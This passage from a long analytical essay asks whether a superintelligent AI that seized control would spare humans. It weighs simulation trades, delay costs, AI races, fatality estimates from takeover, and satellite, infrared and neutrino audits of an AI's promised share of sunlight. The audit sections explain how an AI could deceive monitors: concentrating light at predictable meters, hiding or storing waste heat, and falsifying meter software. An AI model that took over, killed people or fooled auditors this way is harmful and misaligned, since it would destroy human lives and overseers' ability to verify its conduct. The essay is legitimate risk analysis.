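| One in 10 billion | about 10 billion |
| One in 2^75 | about 4 × 10^22 |

Matolcsi agreed that an ideally rational AI would not care how many simulations there were. He wanted to run them anyway, because the first AI to take over might reason more like an ordinary person, who would be more persuaded if most worlds like this one were simulated.

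The last row of the table comes from Soares, who was thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If humans would survive only in branches where 75 coin-flip events all went their way, they could give up everything they owned there and still not secure a single star for humans in the other branches. The figure in the table amounts to about a hundred planets for every star in 4 billion galaxies like the Milky Way. Soares gave 75 events as the point at which the trade is no longer possible, not as his estimate of the odds.

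He also saw a problem in identifying which survivors would give up resources to save us. People in branches that split from ours shortly before the disaster remember being us and would want to save us, but nearly all of those branches are doomed too. Branches that split off generations ago are more likely to survive, but their survivors would have vast numbers of lost populations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. They might also have to compete with other traders. For example, an AI in another branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maker turned its last planet into staples.

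Matolcsi found odds as low as one in 2^75 hard to believe, because wars, elections and illnesses can go many different ways even within a few years, and some of those would affect whether humanity builds AI safely. He and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's own work should lower the chance of an AI takeover by at least one in 10 billion, or else he should be doing something else. A small quantum event could have decided whether Soares was born, so one such event can change the chance of a takeover by about that much, which is far more than one in 2^75.

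Soares accepted that if the count starts 50 years ago, fewer than 75 lucky flips would very likely be enough. His best guess was that it would take more starting from today, though he had not thought about it in detail. He also denied that long odds were a reason to give up, because nobody knows which kind of world this is, and people's choices matter in the worlds where the outcome is still open. Greenblatt conceded that odds of one in 10 billion would also make the trade difficult.

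Another critic said that an AI could, after winning, run simulations of its own that rewarded young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer more than humanity did, and that some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that valued all planets equally would not. The critic suspected that the result would resemble an ordinary settlement, in which the weaker party gets a share roughly proportional to its chance of winning. Such a settlement might keep humanity alive for a billion years or for only one year.

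Matolcsi wanted to commit to the payments now because he feared that his future self, living safely among the stars, would see no point in them. Critics answered that nobody can bind a future self, just as an adult does not feel obliged to spend a fortune on comic books because of a childhood promise. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep such a promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of their money. The AI would not know whether it would be paid either, and one reader suggested that it would put the chance at about half. At those odds, an offer of ten planets is worth only five, and the AI should accept only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its world is a simulation of this kind.

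## Costs of delay and competition that the small fraction omits

The price of leaving Earth its sunlight, at least 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, counts only what a finished swarm gives up. An AI that wants humans to be alive by then must also keep them alive while it builds. The full price f is therefore a sum:

f = s + d + g,

where s is the lasting share, d is what the AI loses by building more slowly, and g is the cost of making sure that humans can't interfere, including any risk that remains. The AI spares humans only if it values their survival at more than the whole sum.

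In the debate over Matolcsi's plan to reward AIs in simulated worlds, one participant pointed out that the AI gives up no sunlight until late. Most of the expected loss from keeping humans alive comes earlier, before the AI is very clever.

### Building on the planet where people live

An AI's first factories would probably be on Earth, near existing mines, power stations and chip plants, and would release their waste heat here. Warming from waste heat would be slight at sixty times humanity's present energy use and unbearable at about 6,000 times. That hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so if the AI's industry doubled every month, Earth would go from slightly warmer to uninhabitable in about seven months.

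Human needs are also a much larger share of an AI's resources early in its expansion. The 800 gigawatts that human bodies use is a negligible part of the Sun's output, but it is 4 percent of the power humanity uses now. The energy stored in living things is also negligible compared with the Sun's, but it could fuel an industry the size of today's for about 30 years.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thought that damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrialisation mattered much more than a Dyson swarm. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by hours or days on the faster timetable he attributes to MIRI.

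The delay could be this short because the AI can move its industry. Suppose it capped its power use on Earth at sixty times humanity's present level and used 1 percent of that for launches. If a tenth of the launch energy went into the cargo, it could send about 19 tonnes a second out of Earth's gravity. Factories in space could then go on doubling without heating Earth. The delay would last until they made up for the growth the AI gave up by capping its power use on Earth. Calculating how long that would take requires knowing the size of the smallest factory that can build copies of itself.

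Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He expects that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use about a trillionth. An AI that cared only a little about people might choose one of the options that use fewer resources, even if most people would hate it.

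### What a day of delay costs

A month's delay matters only if the AI loses something by waiting. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

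Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of disaster matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses very little of the total, while a disaster could lose all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives the loss as a fraction. Because the universe is expanding ever faster, nothing that leaves today can reach a galaxy now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within that distance. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light that leaves a year late stays about one light year behind, so the radius it can reach shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast:

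3 / (16.5 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^-10 a year.

This agrees with Ord's figures of about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies, for each year of delay. The number of galaxies is uncertain, and Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate was much lower, but the fraction hardly depends on it. The fraction is also nearly the same for slower probes, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light. At this rate, losing 1 percent of the total would take 50 million years. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The precipice* that such a slow loss does not justify a "grand strategy of haste".

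Even so, the loss from delay is far larger than the loss from leaving Earth its sunlight. Ord puts the starlight of the whole reachable region at 4 × 10^46 watts, and Earth's sunlight is about 4 × 10^-30 of that. The table converts several losses into the length of delay that would lose the same fraction. These delays come from dividing each fraction by Ord's yearly loss, a comparison Ord does not make.

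| Cost or budget | Fraction of what the AI could reach | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, kept permanently | 4 × 10^-30 | less than a trillionth of a second |
| The Sun's whole output | 10^-20 | about 1.5 thousandths of a second |
| A budget of one trillionth | 10^-12 | about 2 days |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 1 month |
| A budget of one billionth | 10^-9 | 5 years |

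An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for humans could give them the equivalent of a hundred million Suns. But waiting a month for them to get into shelters would lose it 17 times what it is willing to give up. An AI willing to give up a billionth could wait for years. Christiano's argument from tiny amounts of kindness therefore still holds after accounting for delay if the AI is willing to give up a fraction nearer a billionth than a trillionth, or if it can protect people within two days.

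These figures apply to an AI that wants as much as it can get from the whole reachable universe, values each additional galaxy as much as the last, and doesn't care when it gets them. Bostrom identified the same features in human values. Delay matters this much to people who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and discount far-future lives little or not at all.

An AI with ambitions only in the solar system would weigh the losses differently. The sun has about 5 billion years of steady sunlight left, so a year's delay would lose the AI one part in 5 billion of it. Leaving Earth its sunlight for that whole period would lose the AI at least as much as a delay of a little over two years, which is far more than it would lose by taking a month for precautions.

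An impatient AI would lose much more from delay. If it discounted the future by 10 percent a year and would give up only a trillionth of what it values, it would wait less than a thousandth of a second. Redwood Research warns that slight concern for humans may not save them if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. At a discount rate of about 0.001 percent a year, it would lose about a millionth. But an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with humans beforehand.

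### How many people might die

Redwood Research lists three possible causes of death from an AI takeover. Industrial expansion might make Earth unlivable, the takeover itself might involve mass killing, or the AI might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. Greenblatt calls his numbers guesses and the notes "pretty low-effort".

| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Wider toll |
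|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because someone else would give it something in return. Greenblatt then allows a 15 to 20 percent chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI might be impatient, AIs might be competing with each other, or the AI might never get around to it. He observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of tiny tasks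 that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

John Clark Levin (2026) objects that people would fight rather than wait quietly while the oceans boiled. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. He expects either few people or nearly everyone to die, because hospitals, power grids and armies limit the damage until they fail, after which survivors are much easier to kill. If AIs take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average.

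Levin's argument is strongest for a slow takeover, in which factories damage the planet while humans still have armies. Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion concerns an AI that already has effectively all the power, and by then human resistance might make little difference. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate at all how many galaxies it would lose by letting humans survive. He says that when present AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. If later AIs fail in the same way, humans are much less protected by how little an AI would lose by sparing them.

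### Preventing a second superintelligence

Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing everyone looks easier than watching everyone, especially if people are trying to avoid being watched. He asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind.

Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could contain humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and that the remaining chance of serious inconvenience would be much less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person. The guards could run people's habitats and control the local technology, and their power use need not be large compared with that of human bodies.

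This argument is convincing for an AI with a finished swarm. If the guards used ten times as much power as the people they watched, they would need 8 × 10^12 watts, about two parts in 10^14 of the Sun's output. An AI running on today's energy supply would have to use 40 percent of it for the same guards. It could save power by guarding chip factories and data centres instead of people, since nobody could build a rival AI without those facilities. In both cases, humans would survive but would not control their own technology.

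Even after an AI guards against humans, the remaining risk could outweigh the resources spent on guarding. For an AI with the goals Bostrom describes, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as five years of delay. If the AI valued human survival at a trillionth of its resources, it would spare humans only if the risk from them were below one in a trillion. Christiano's estimate allows for this, since he says "much less" than one in a billion and is thinking of inconvenience, not total defeat. But a weak AI is unlikely to be that sure of its safety. Christiano lists weak AIs that have no gentler way to rule out a human threat among the most likely causes of mass death.

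### Several AIs in a race

Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human deaths is war between powerful AIs. An AI that waits a few days loses almost none of the reachable universe to the delay itself, but it could lose a much larger share to a rival that doesn't wait.

A simple model shows how much the rival changes the price. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, their industries double in every period T, and they finally divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a time t to protect humans, its share is

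1 / (1 + 2^(t/T)).

Without a pause, each AI gets half. If industry doubles every month, a two-day pause reduces the careful AI's share to about 48.8 percent. That is a loss of more than a hundredth of everything, whereas a lone AI would lose a trillionth by pausing that long. A one-month pause reduces the careful AI's share to a third, and a one-year pause reduces it to about one part in 4,000.

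Earth's sunlight matters far less to such a race, because doing without it would hardly slow an AI's growth.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, studied what such competition does over many generations of space settlers. In his model, settlers gather resources at a star and then launch probes, most of which fail on the way. Nobody enforces ownership of unsettled stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. If a journey covers a distance x, the time from one landing to the next is T, and each colony founds G new ones on average, the settlers at the front are those who achieve

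the greatest x/T for which G ≥ 1.

Each colony at the front founds only one successor on average, because if it founded more, some settlers could leave earlier or fly farther without dying out, and they would pull ahead. Whatever they value, settlers fall behind if they use resources for anything that doesn't help them advance.

The survivors of this selection need not use up whole stars. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile, so racing AIs might never build a complete swarm around the Sun. This would not protect Earth, because its factories, ores and living things are the kind of resource a settler could use quickly. Hanson also finds two cases in which settlers should launch no probes until growth at home slows, so a race for the stars could begin with a long period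 of intense industry here.

The model describes settlers who have competed for a long time, so it may not fit the first AI to leave Earth. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg points out that Hanson's settlers make short journeys, so selection acts over many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends probes over very long distances, with few generations and limited use of resources. An AI that spared only Earth would be delayed only once, rather than at every star. But if nobody enforced ownership, even one delay could lose it a great deal, because a rival with equally fast probes and a month's lead would arrive first wherever both were going.

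Whether there would be a race at all is disputed. Soares, replying to Christiano, did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. An AI that had already won could delay and lose only as much as a lone AI would. With several AIs, the outcome depends on whether they can coordinate. Hanson (2008) likewise says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how humanity's descendants treat space depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

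If every AI agreed to pause for the same month, none would fall behind, and together they would lose only 1.7 × 10^-11 of what they could reach. Each would have to trust the others to stop, since one that didn't could gain a large advantage in a few weeks. To protect people, the agreement would need to cover every AI capable of starting its own industrial expansion and take effect before any of them started.

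## Measuring how much of the Sun's energy is taken

Satellites already measure the sunlight that reaches Earth, so humans could use them to check that it stays above an agreed minimum. To check what fraction of the Sun's energy the AI takes, they would need other measurements, such as the AI's waste heat and the neutrinos from the Sun's core.

### The light meter above the atmosphere

Satellites have measured total solar irradiance, the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere at all wavelengths, since 1978. *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* (2016) explains that scientists adjust the figure to Earth's average distance from the Sun. The unadjusted figure ranges from about 1,408 watts per square metre in January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, to about 1,317 in July. Without this adjustment, sunlight would fall below a required minimum of 1,361 watts per square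 metre every northern summer.

The TSIS-1 mission put the Total Irradiance Monitor, one of the most accurate light meters, on the International Space Station in December 2017. NASA's *Total Solar Irradiance Monitor* describes the instrument's sensors as electrical substitution radiometers. In each sensor, an electric heater keeps a black cavity at a constant temperature. When a shutter opens and sunlight enters the cavity through an opening of known area, the heater needs less power. The drop in heater power equals the power of the absorbed sunlight, and dividing it by the area of the opening gives the irradiance.

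Kopp, Harber and colleagues (2023) give the mission's targets as four measurements a day, accurate to 100 parts per million, with 350 parts per million as the minimum acceptable accuracy. NASA's *TSIS TIM Level 3 Total Solar Irradiance 24-Hour Means* reports that the instrument has reached 350 parts per million and that its readings drift by less than 10 parts per million a year. The Sun's own output varies by more than this, rising and falling by about 0.1 percent (1,000 parts per million) over an 11-year cycle. *Solar Irradiance Variability and Climate* (2013) also describes dips that last about a week, when large sunspots cross the side of the Sun that faces Earth.

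| What could hide a dimming | Watts per square metre | Over the whole Earth, in watts |
|---|---|---|
| A year's drift in the instrument | 0.014 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| Error in the instrument's absolute reading | 0.48 | 6 × 10^13 |
| The solar cycle | 1.4 | 1.7 × 10^14 |

The smallest dimming humans could detect depends on how fast it happens. A sudden drop of 0.1 percent with no sunspot to explain it would stand out within days. A slow loss of the same size could be mistaken for the declining half of a solar cycle for about five years. To find it, auditors would compare the Sun's irradiance in the quietest years of successive cycles. In a composite record by Clerbaux and Velazquez Blazquez, these values have stayed close to 1,361.0 watts per square metre. The instrument might drift by 0.15 watts per square metre over 11 years, so this comparison could reveal a lasting loss of little more than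 0.01 percent.

This measurement works only if the record has no breaks. Readings from older instruments differed by more than the whole solar-cycle variation, according to *Solar cycle variation in solar irradiance* (2014), so scientists join the records by running old and new instruments at the same time. After a break, they would have to rely on absolute accuracy, which *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021) puts at about 0.03 percent. Auditors would therefore want at least two working instruments at all times. They could set the floor at a yearly average of 1,360 watts per square metre, one watt below the Sun's quiet level. That gap is about twice the instrument's error, so neither normal solar variation nor instrument error would be likely to cause a false alarm.

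The black cavity absorbs infrared as well as visible light, so the waste heat from a complete swarm could be enough to give a normal reading on a meter with a wide enough view. TSIS-1 also carries a Spectral Irradiance Monitor, which measures wavelengths separately (LASP, *Total and Spectral Solar Irradiance Sensor*). This instrument would show that the visible light was missing.

None of these instruments can check what fraction of the Sun's output is left. Suppose the AI has promised to leave 1 percent and builds a swarm at Mercury's distance that is closed except for the gap Earth needs for its sunlight. The gap lets out 0.0014 percent of the Sun's light, about one seven-hundredth of the promised amount, but the reading at Earth is still 1,361 watts per square metre. A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would leave the reading unchanged without any gap.

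### The balance of light and heat

Auditors could look instead for the energy after the AI has used it. Wright and colleagues set out the necessary bookkeeping in 2014, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, so that astronomers could look for the waste heat of other civilisations:

α + ε = γ + ν.

Each symbol is a power divided by the star's total output:

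- α is the starlight that the civilisation collects.
- ε is the power it generates from anything else, such as nuclear fuel.
- γ is the waste heat it radiates.
- ν is the energy it disposes of in any other way, for example as radio waves, neutrinos, the motion of spacecraft or newly made matter.

The equation follows from conservation of energy, as long as the civilisation is not accumulating energy. If ε and ν are both close to zero, γ equals α, and measuring the waste heat shows how much starlight the civilisation has taken. This holds even if its machines become more efficient. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) notes that the amount of waste heat cannot be used to infer how efficiently the technology works, unless the technology's purpose is to send out coherent signals such as laser beams.

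A large ε would mislead auditors in the other direction. Wright and colleagues calculate that a machine feeding one Jupiter mass into a spinning black hole over 5 billion years, at 40 percent efficiency, would supply about as much power as the Sun. An AI with such a machine could give off a lot of heat without taking any sunlight.

The temperature of the heat depends on the size of the swarm. A complete shell at distance R from the Sun has to radiate the whole solar luminosity L from its outer surface, so

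T = (L / 4πR²σ)^(1/4),

where σ is the constant in the Stefan–Boltzmann law. At Earth's distance, one astronomical unit (AU), the temperature comes to about 394 kelvin, or 121 degrees Celsius. A shell at 2 AU has four times the area and a temperature of about 278 kelvin, or 5 degrees. Wright and colleagues quote 250 and 290 kelvin for a shell at 1 AU. Those figures are closer to the temperature of a small separate object at that distance, which can lose heat in every direction. In a complete shell, heat radiated inwards only strikes another part of the shell.

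Radiation at these temperatures peaks at wavelengths of roughly 7 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, where the Sun itself is faint. At longer infrared wavelengths, a swarm's brightness compared with its star's is about

γ(T_star/T_waste)³.

If a swarm took 1 percent of the Sun's light and radiated it away at 278 kelvin, the swarm would be about 90 times as bright as the Sun at those wavelengths. In visible light, the Sun would be only 1 percent dimmer.

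### Searches around other stars

Astronomers have used this contrast to look for swarms elsewhere, and have learned how easily they can mistake natural sources of infrared for swarms. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. It combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with near-infrared measurements from the 2MASS survey and longer-wavelength infrared measurements from the WISE satellite. About 320,000 of the stars had usable detections at WISE's two longest wavelengths.

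The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars inside partial swarms with temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin. About 11,000 stars matched a model closely. A neural network then removed those in dusty clouds, because warm dust can look like a swarm. After further checks and a visual inspection of the images, seven candidates remained, labelled A to G, all red dwarfs. The best-fitting models had swarms that caught between 7 and 17 percent of the starlight.

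Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars had normal masses and sizes. The stars whose spectra they examined showed no signs of youth; a young star might have had a thick disc of dust that would explain the infrared.

A better explanation is that the infrared came from dusty galaxies behind the stars. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy's infrared can be added to that of a star that appears close to it in the sky. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to A, B and G, although red dwarfs very rarely emit steady radio waves. They proposed that dusty galaxies could account for all seven candidates. Using sharper radio images, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025),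 in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, traced the source near G to a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then searched older images. They found strong evidence of background sources for B and C and suggestive evidence for A, but no obvious sign of one for D. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe D and E and found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. This settled the case of D, whose star supplied only about 2 percent of the light at a wavelength of 15 thousandths of a millimetre. Of the original seven candidates, only F now lacks a clear or likely background source, though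 it shows marginal signs of one.

The original team had considered background galaxies but expected only a few chance alignments. They estimated the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a star at about 1 in 80,000, and applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at the longest wavelengths. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright enough. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. This is too high, since the other checks would have removed many of them, but it shows how the team could have underestimated the problem.

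Searches of whole galaxies have not found a swarm either. Curtis and colleagues (2026), in the fifth paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and active black holes in 129 nearby galaxies. Adding swarms to the models did not improve the fit for any galaxy. They also made 1,419 test spectra, most with an artificial swarm signal, and found that they could detect swarms that took 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. Auditors of the Sun could test their methods the same way, by adding a false signal of known size to the data and checking whether they could detect it.

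Background galaxies would interfere little with measurements of a swarm around the Sun, because the swarm would cover so much of Earth's sky. The main natural source of confusion would be dust between the planets, which turns only about a ten-millionth of the Sun's light into heat.

### Counting neutrinos

The Sun's neutrinos could still be counted if a swarm blocked its light, because they pass through ordinary matter almost without effect. Fusion in the Sun's core makes two neutrinos for each helium nucleus, so counting them gives the rate of fusion and, from that, the Sun's power. Neutrinos leave the Sun within about two seconds, according to *The Recent Results of the Solar Neutrino Measurement in Borexino* (2011). The energy released with them in the core takes on the order of 100,000 years to emerge as light.

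The Borexino experiment counted solar neutrinos under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy until 2021. *Solar Neutrino Physics with Borexino* (2018) describes its detector as a sphere of about 300 tonnes of liquid that gave off a faint flash when a neutrino struck an electron. *Borexino results on neutrinos from the Sun and Earth* (2021) reports that the experimenters checked that the count of one group of neutrinos varied with Earth's distance from the Sun, to confirm that the group came from the Sun.

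The most useful neutrinos for this purpose come from the fusion of two protons. This reaction begins the chain that supplies about 99 percent of the Sun's power, according to *Simultaneous Precision Spectroscopy of pp, 7Be, and pep Solar Neutrinos with Borexino* (2017). *An Experimental Review of Solar Neutrinos* (2015) reports that Borexino measured 66 ± 7 billion of these neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Solar models predict about 60 billion for a Sun whose fusion matches its present light. By simple scaling, Borexino's measurement corresponds to about (4.2 ± 0.45) × 10^26 watts, which agrees with the 3.8 × 10^26 watts measured from sunlight.

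Later work left the uncertainty at about 11 percent, according to *Solar fusion III* (2024). A rigorous comparison between the Sun's fusion and its light requires an uncertainty of 1 percent, according to *An Experimental Review of Solar Neutrinos*.

### An audit of 1 percent

Suppose the AI has promised to let at least 1 percent of the Sun's light escape uncollected, and has built a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance. The methods for measuring irradiance, infrared light and neutrinos are established, but nobody has combined the three to audit a swarm or placed light meters all around the Sun. The calculation below therefore applies the accuracy of existing instruments to an imaginary case.

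Neutrino measurements give the Sun's total power, from which auditors can calculate the promised share. If a detector as good as Borexino puts the total at 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the promised 1 percent is 3.8 × 10^24 watts, give or take 11 percent. Auditors could accept an error of that size in the share. But they could not find the share by subtracting the AI's take from the Sun's total, because an 11 percent error in the total is eleven times the share.

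Auditors would need meters outside the swarm in many directions to measure the light that escapes. Suppose they take 10,000 readings in random directions, and the swarm is closed except for gaps that let sunlight straight through. If the gaps make up 1 percent of the sphere, about 100 readings will show full sunlight, and that number will typically vary by about 10 by chance. If the AI leaves only 0.1 percent open, about 10 will.

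Infrared telescopes would measure the waste heat. Zackrisson and colleagues allow for a 2 percent calibration error in the Webb telescope's brightness measurements. Even if auditors could measure the heat in every direction to within 2 percent, they could not tell a swarm that left all the promised light from one that left only a tenth of it.

| Measurement | AI leaves 1% | AI leaves 0.1% | Typical error |
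|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at Earth, through its gap | 1,361 W/m² | 1,361 W/m² | 0.48 W/m² |
| Sun's power, from neutrinos | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^25 W |
| Waste heat | 3.79 × 10^26 W | 3.83 × 10^26 W | 8 × 10^24 W |
| Readings that show sunlight, out of 10,000 | about 100 | about 10 | 10 and 3 |

Only the scattered light meters reveal the cheating, because they measure the small remainder directly. For a promise to take no more than 1 percent, heat would be the better measure. Waste heat of 3.8 × 10^24 watts would indicate that the AI was keeping its promise, and twice that would suggest that it was not. A 2 percent error is too small to make one look like the other.

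An AI that knew where the meters were could make them overstate how much sunlight escapes. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each meter receives light through a patch of the swarm that covers 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, so 10,000 meters would together cover less than 14 percent of it. If the AI opened a hundredth of each patch and closed everything else, the meters would show an average of 1 percent of normal sunlight, while only 0.14 percent of the Sun's light escaped. Covering the whole sphere at once would take at least 74,000 meters. With fewer, auditors would have to move them in ways the AI could not predict, which might be impossible against a superintelligence.

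The meters would also have to be farther from the Sun than any collector. If they orbited at Earth's distance, the AI could let 1 percent of the light pass them and collect it beyond Jupiter. Auditors would therefore need to search the outer solar system for warm objects. They would have to build and operate the instruments themselves, because an AI that controlled the meters' software could falsify any of their readings.

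### Hiding the heat

An AI that directed its waste heat away from Earth would still have to hide it from telescopes in other directions. Mirrors cannot make radiation brighter than its source, so a swarm that concentrates its heat into a smaller part of the sky must become hotter or larger. To send all its heat into one hundredth of the sky, a complete swarm at 1 AU would have to run at about 1,250 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium, or become ten times as wide. A telescope outside the beam would then detect little sunlight or heat, even though the Sun's neutrinos still indicated normal power. Auditors would know that something was wrong, but not how much energy the AI was using.

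Lasers, radio beams and other orderly forms of energy can carry away more. Wright and colleagues show from the limit on heat engines that at least this fraction of the collected starlight must become waste heat:

T_waste/T_star.

For radiators at 290 kelvin and a star at 5,800 kelvin, at least 5 percent of the energy taken must leave as waste heat. If auditors saw waste heat equal to 1 percent of the Sun's output, they could conclude only that the AI had taken between 1 and 20 percent of that output, even if it had no other source of power.

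Colder radiators would lower the minimum and move the heat to wavelengths that many infrared telescopes do not cover. Project Hephaistos did not look for swarms below 100 kelvin. But the area needed grows as 1/T⁴, so radiators at a tenth of the temperature need 10,000 times the area. A complete shell at 100 AU, more than three times as far out as Neptune, would be at about 39 kelvin. Even at one gram per square metre, it would have nearly half of Earth's mass. It would also enclose Earth and block the stars, so people would notice it.

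Far-infrared and microwave telescopes could look for smaller cold radiators. Curtis and colleagues describe an extreme version of such a search, in which the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for whole galaxies hidden behind screens only slightly warmer than the cosmic background radiation. He found none among roughly 3 million galaxies. That result rules out only complete screens, so it helps little in finding a cold radiator that handles a few percent of one star's light.

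An AI could also store energy, but the balance assumes that none is stored. Wright and colleagues estimate that the planets' orbits involve about 10^35 joules and the chemical bonds in their material about 10^36. The Sun's full output would fill stores of those sizes in about 8 and 80 years. An AI that secretly took an extra 0.9 percent of that output could keep filling the larger store for about 9,000 years. It would still give off some heat, but auditors might not notice it against the heat from the rest of the swarm.

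Sending energy away as matter would remove the need to store it. Turning that extra 0.9 percent into matter would produce nearly 40,000 tonnes a second, but no one knows how to do this on such a scale. Launching spacecraft would be more practical. In four weeks, the extra 0.9 percent would supply enough energy to launch Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic probes.

The largest store for captured energy would be the Sun. Lifting its matter out of its own gravity would absorb as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years, and most of that energy need never appear as heat. Auditors could detect the missing sunlight with light meters, but they would have to measure the Sun's mass to find out where the energy had gone.

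## Weighing and dividing matter

An agreement with a superintelligence could divide the solar system's matter as well as its sunlight. One advantage for auditors is that astronomers can measure matter's gravitational pull from far away. But a kilogram of hydrogen deep inside Jupiter has the same pull as a kilogram of iron on a small asteroid, even though a builder would usually much prefer the iron.

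### Equal masses and unequal shares

The Sun has about 99.87 percent of the solar system's mass, and the table shows where most of the rest is. The planets' masses come from spacecraft tracking. *Studying the solar system with the International Pulsar Timing Array* (Caballero, Guo and colleagues, 2018) lists them for every planet except Earth. In *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018) calculated the masses of the asteroid belt and the Kuiper belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, from the belts' pull on planets and spacecraft. The fourth column gives the energy needed to lift one kilogram out of the body's gravity, starting from its surface or cloud tops.

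| Body | Mass in kilograms | Share of all matter outside the Sun | Megajoules to lift 1 kg | Mostly made of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 71% | 1,770 | hydrogen, helium |
| Saturn | 5.7 × 10^26 | 21% | 630 | hydrogen, helium |
| Neptune | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.8% | 280 | ices, hydrogen, helium |
| Uranus | 8.7 × 10^25 | 3.3% | 230 | ices, hydrogen, helium |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 0.2% | 63 | rock, iron |
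| Mercury | 3.3 × 10^23 | 0.01% | 9 | iron, rock |
| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.004% | less than 1 | ice, rock |
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.00009% | less than 0.2 | rock, metal |

Suppose an AI promised humans 1 percent of all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun. That is 2.7 × 10^25 kilograms, about four and a half times the mass of Earth. The AI could deliver all of this as gas in Jupiter and keep all four rocky planets, including Earth, because together they make up less than half a percent of the matter outside the Sun. Lifting the humans' share out of Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about four years.

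The usefulness of matter also depends on its location and composition. The Kuiper belt has about 50 times as much matter as the asteroid belt, and lifting it off the small bodies there takes little energy, but a solar collector at that distance would receive less than one watt per square metre. Mercury has more than twice the mass of the silicon in Peters's partial swarm, but it doesn't contain enough silicon to supply it.

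Humans and a superintelligence may value the same material very differently. Nobody today can build a reactor that fuses ordinary hydrogen, so humans would have little use for Jupiter's. A superintelligence that could build one would get about 350,000 times as much energy from each kilogram as it needed to lift that kilogram out of Jupiter's gravity, and might want Jupiter more than all the rocky planets. An agreement could avoid some of this trouble by listing amounts of iron, silicon, water and other materials separately, and specifying where humans would receive them.

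### The one-eighth principle

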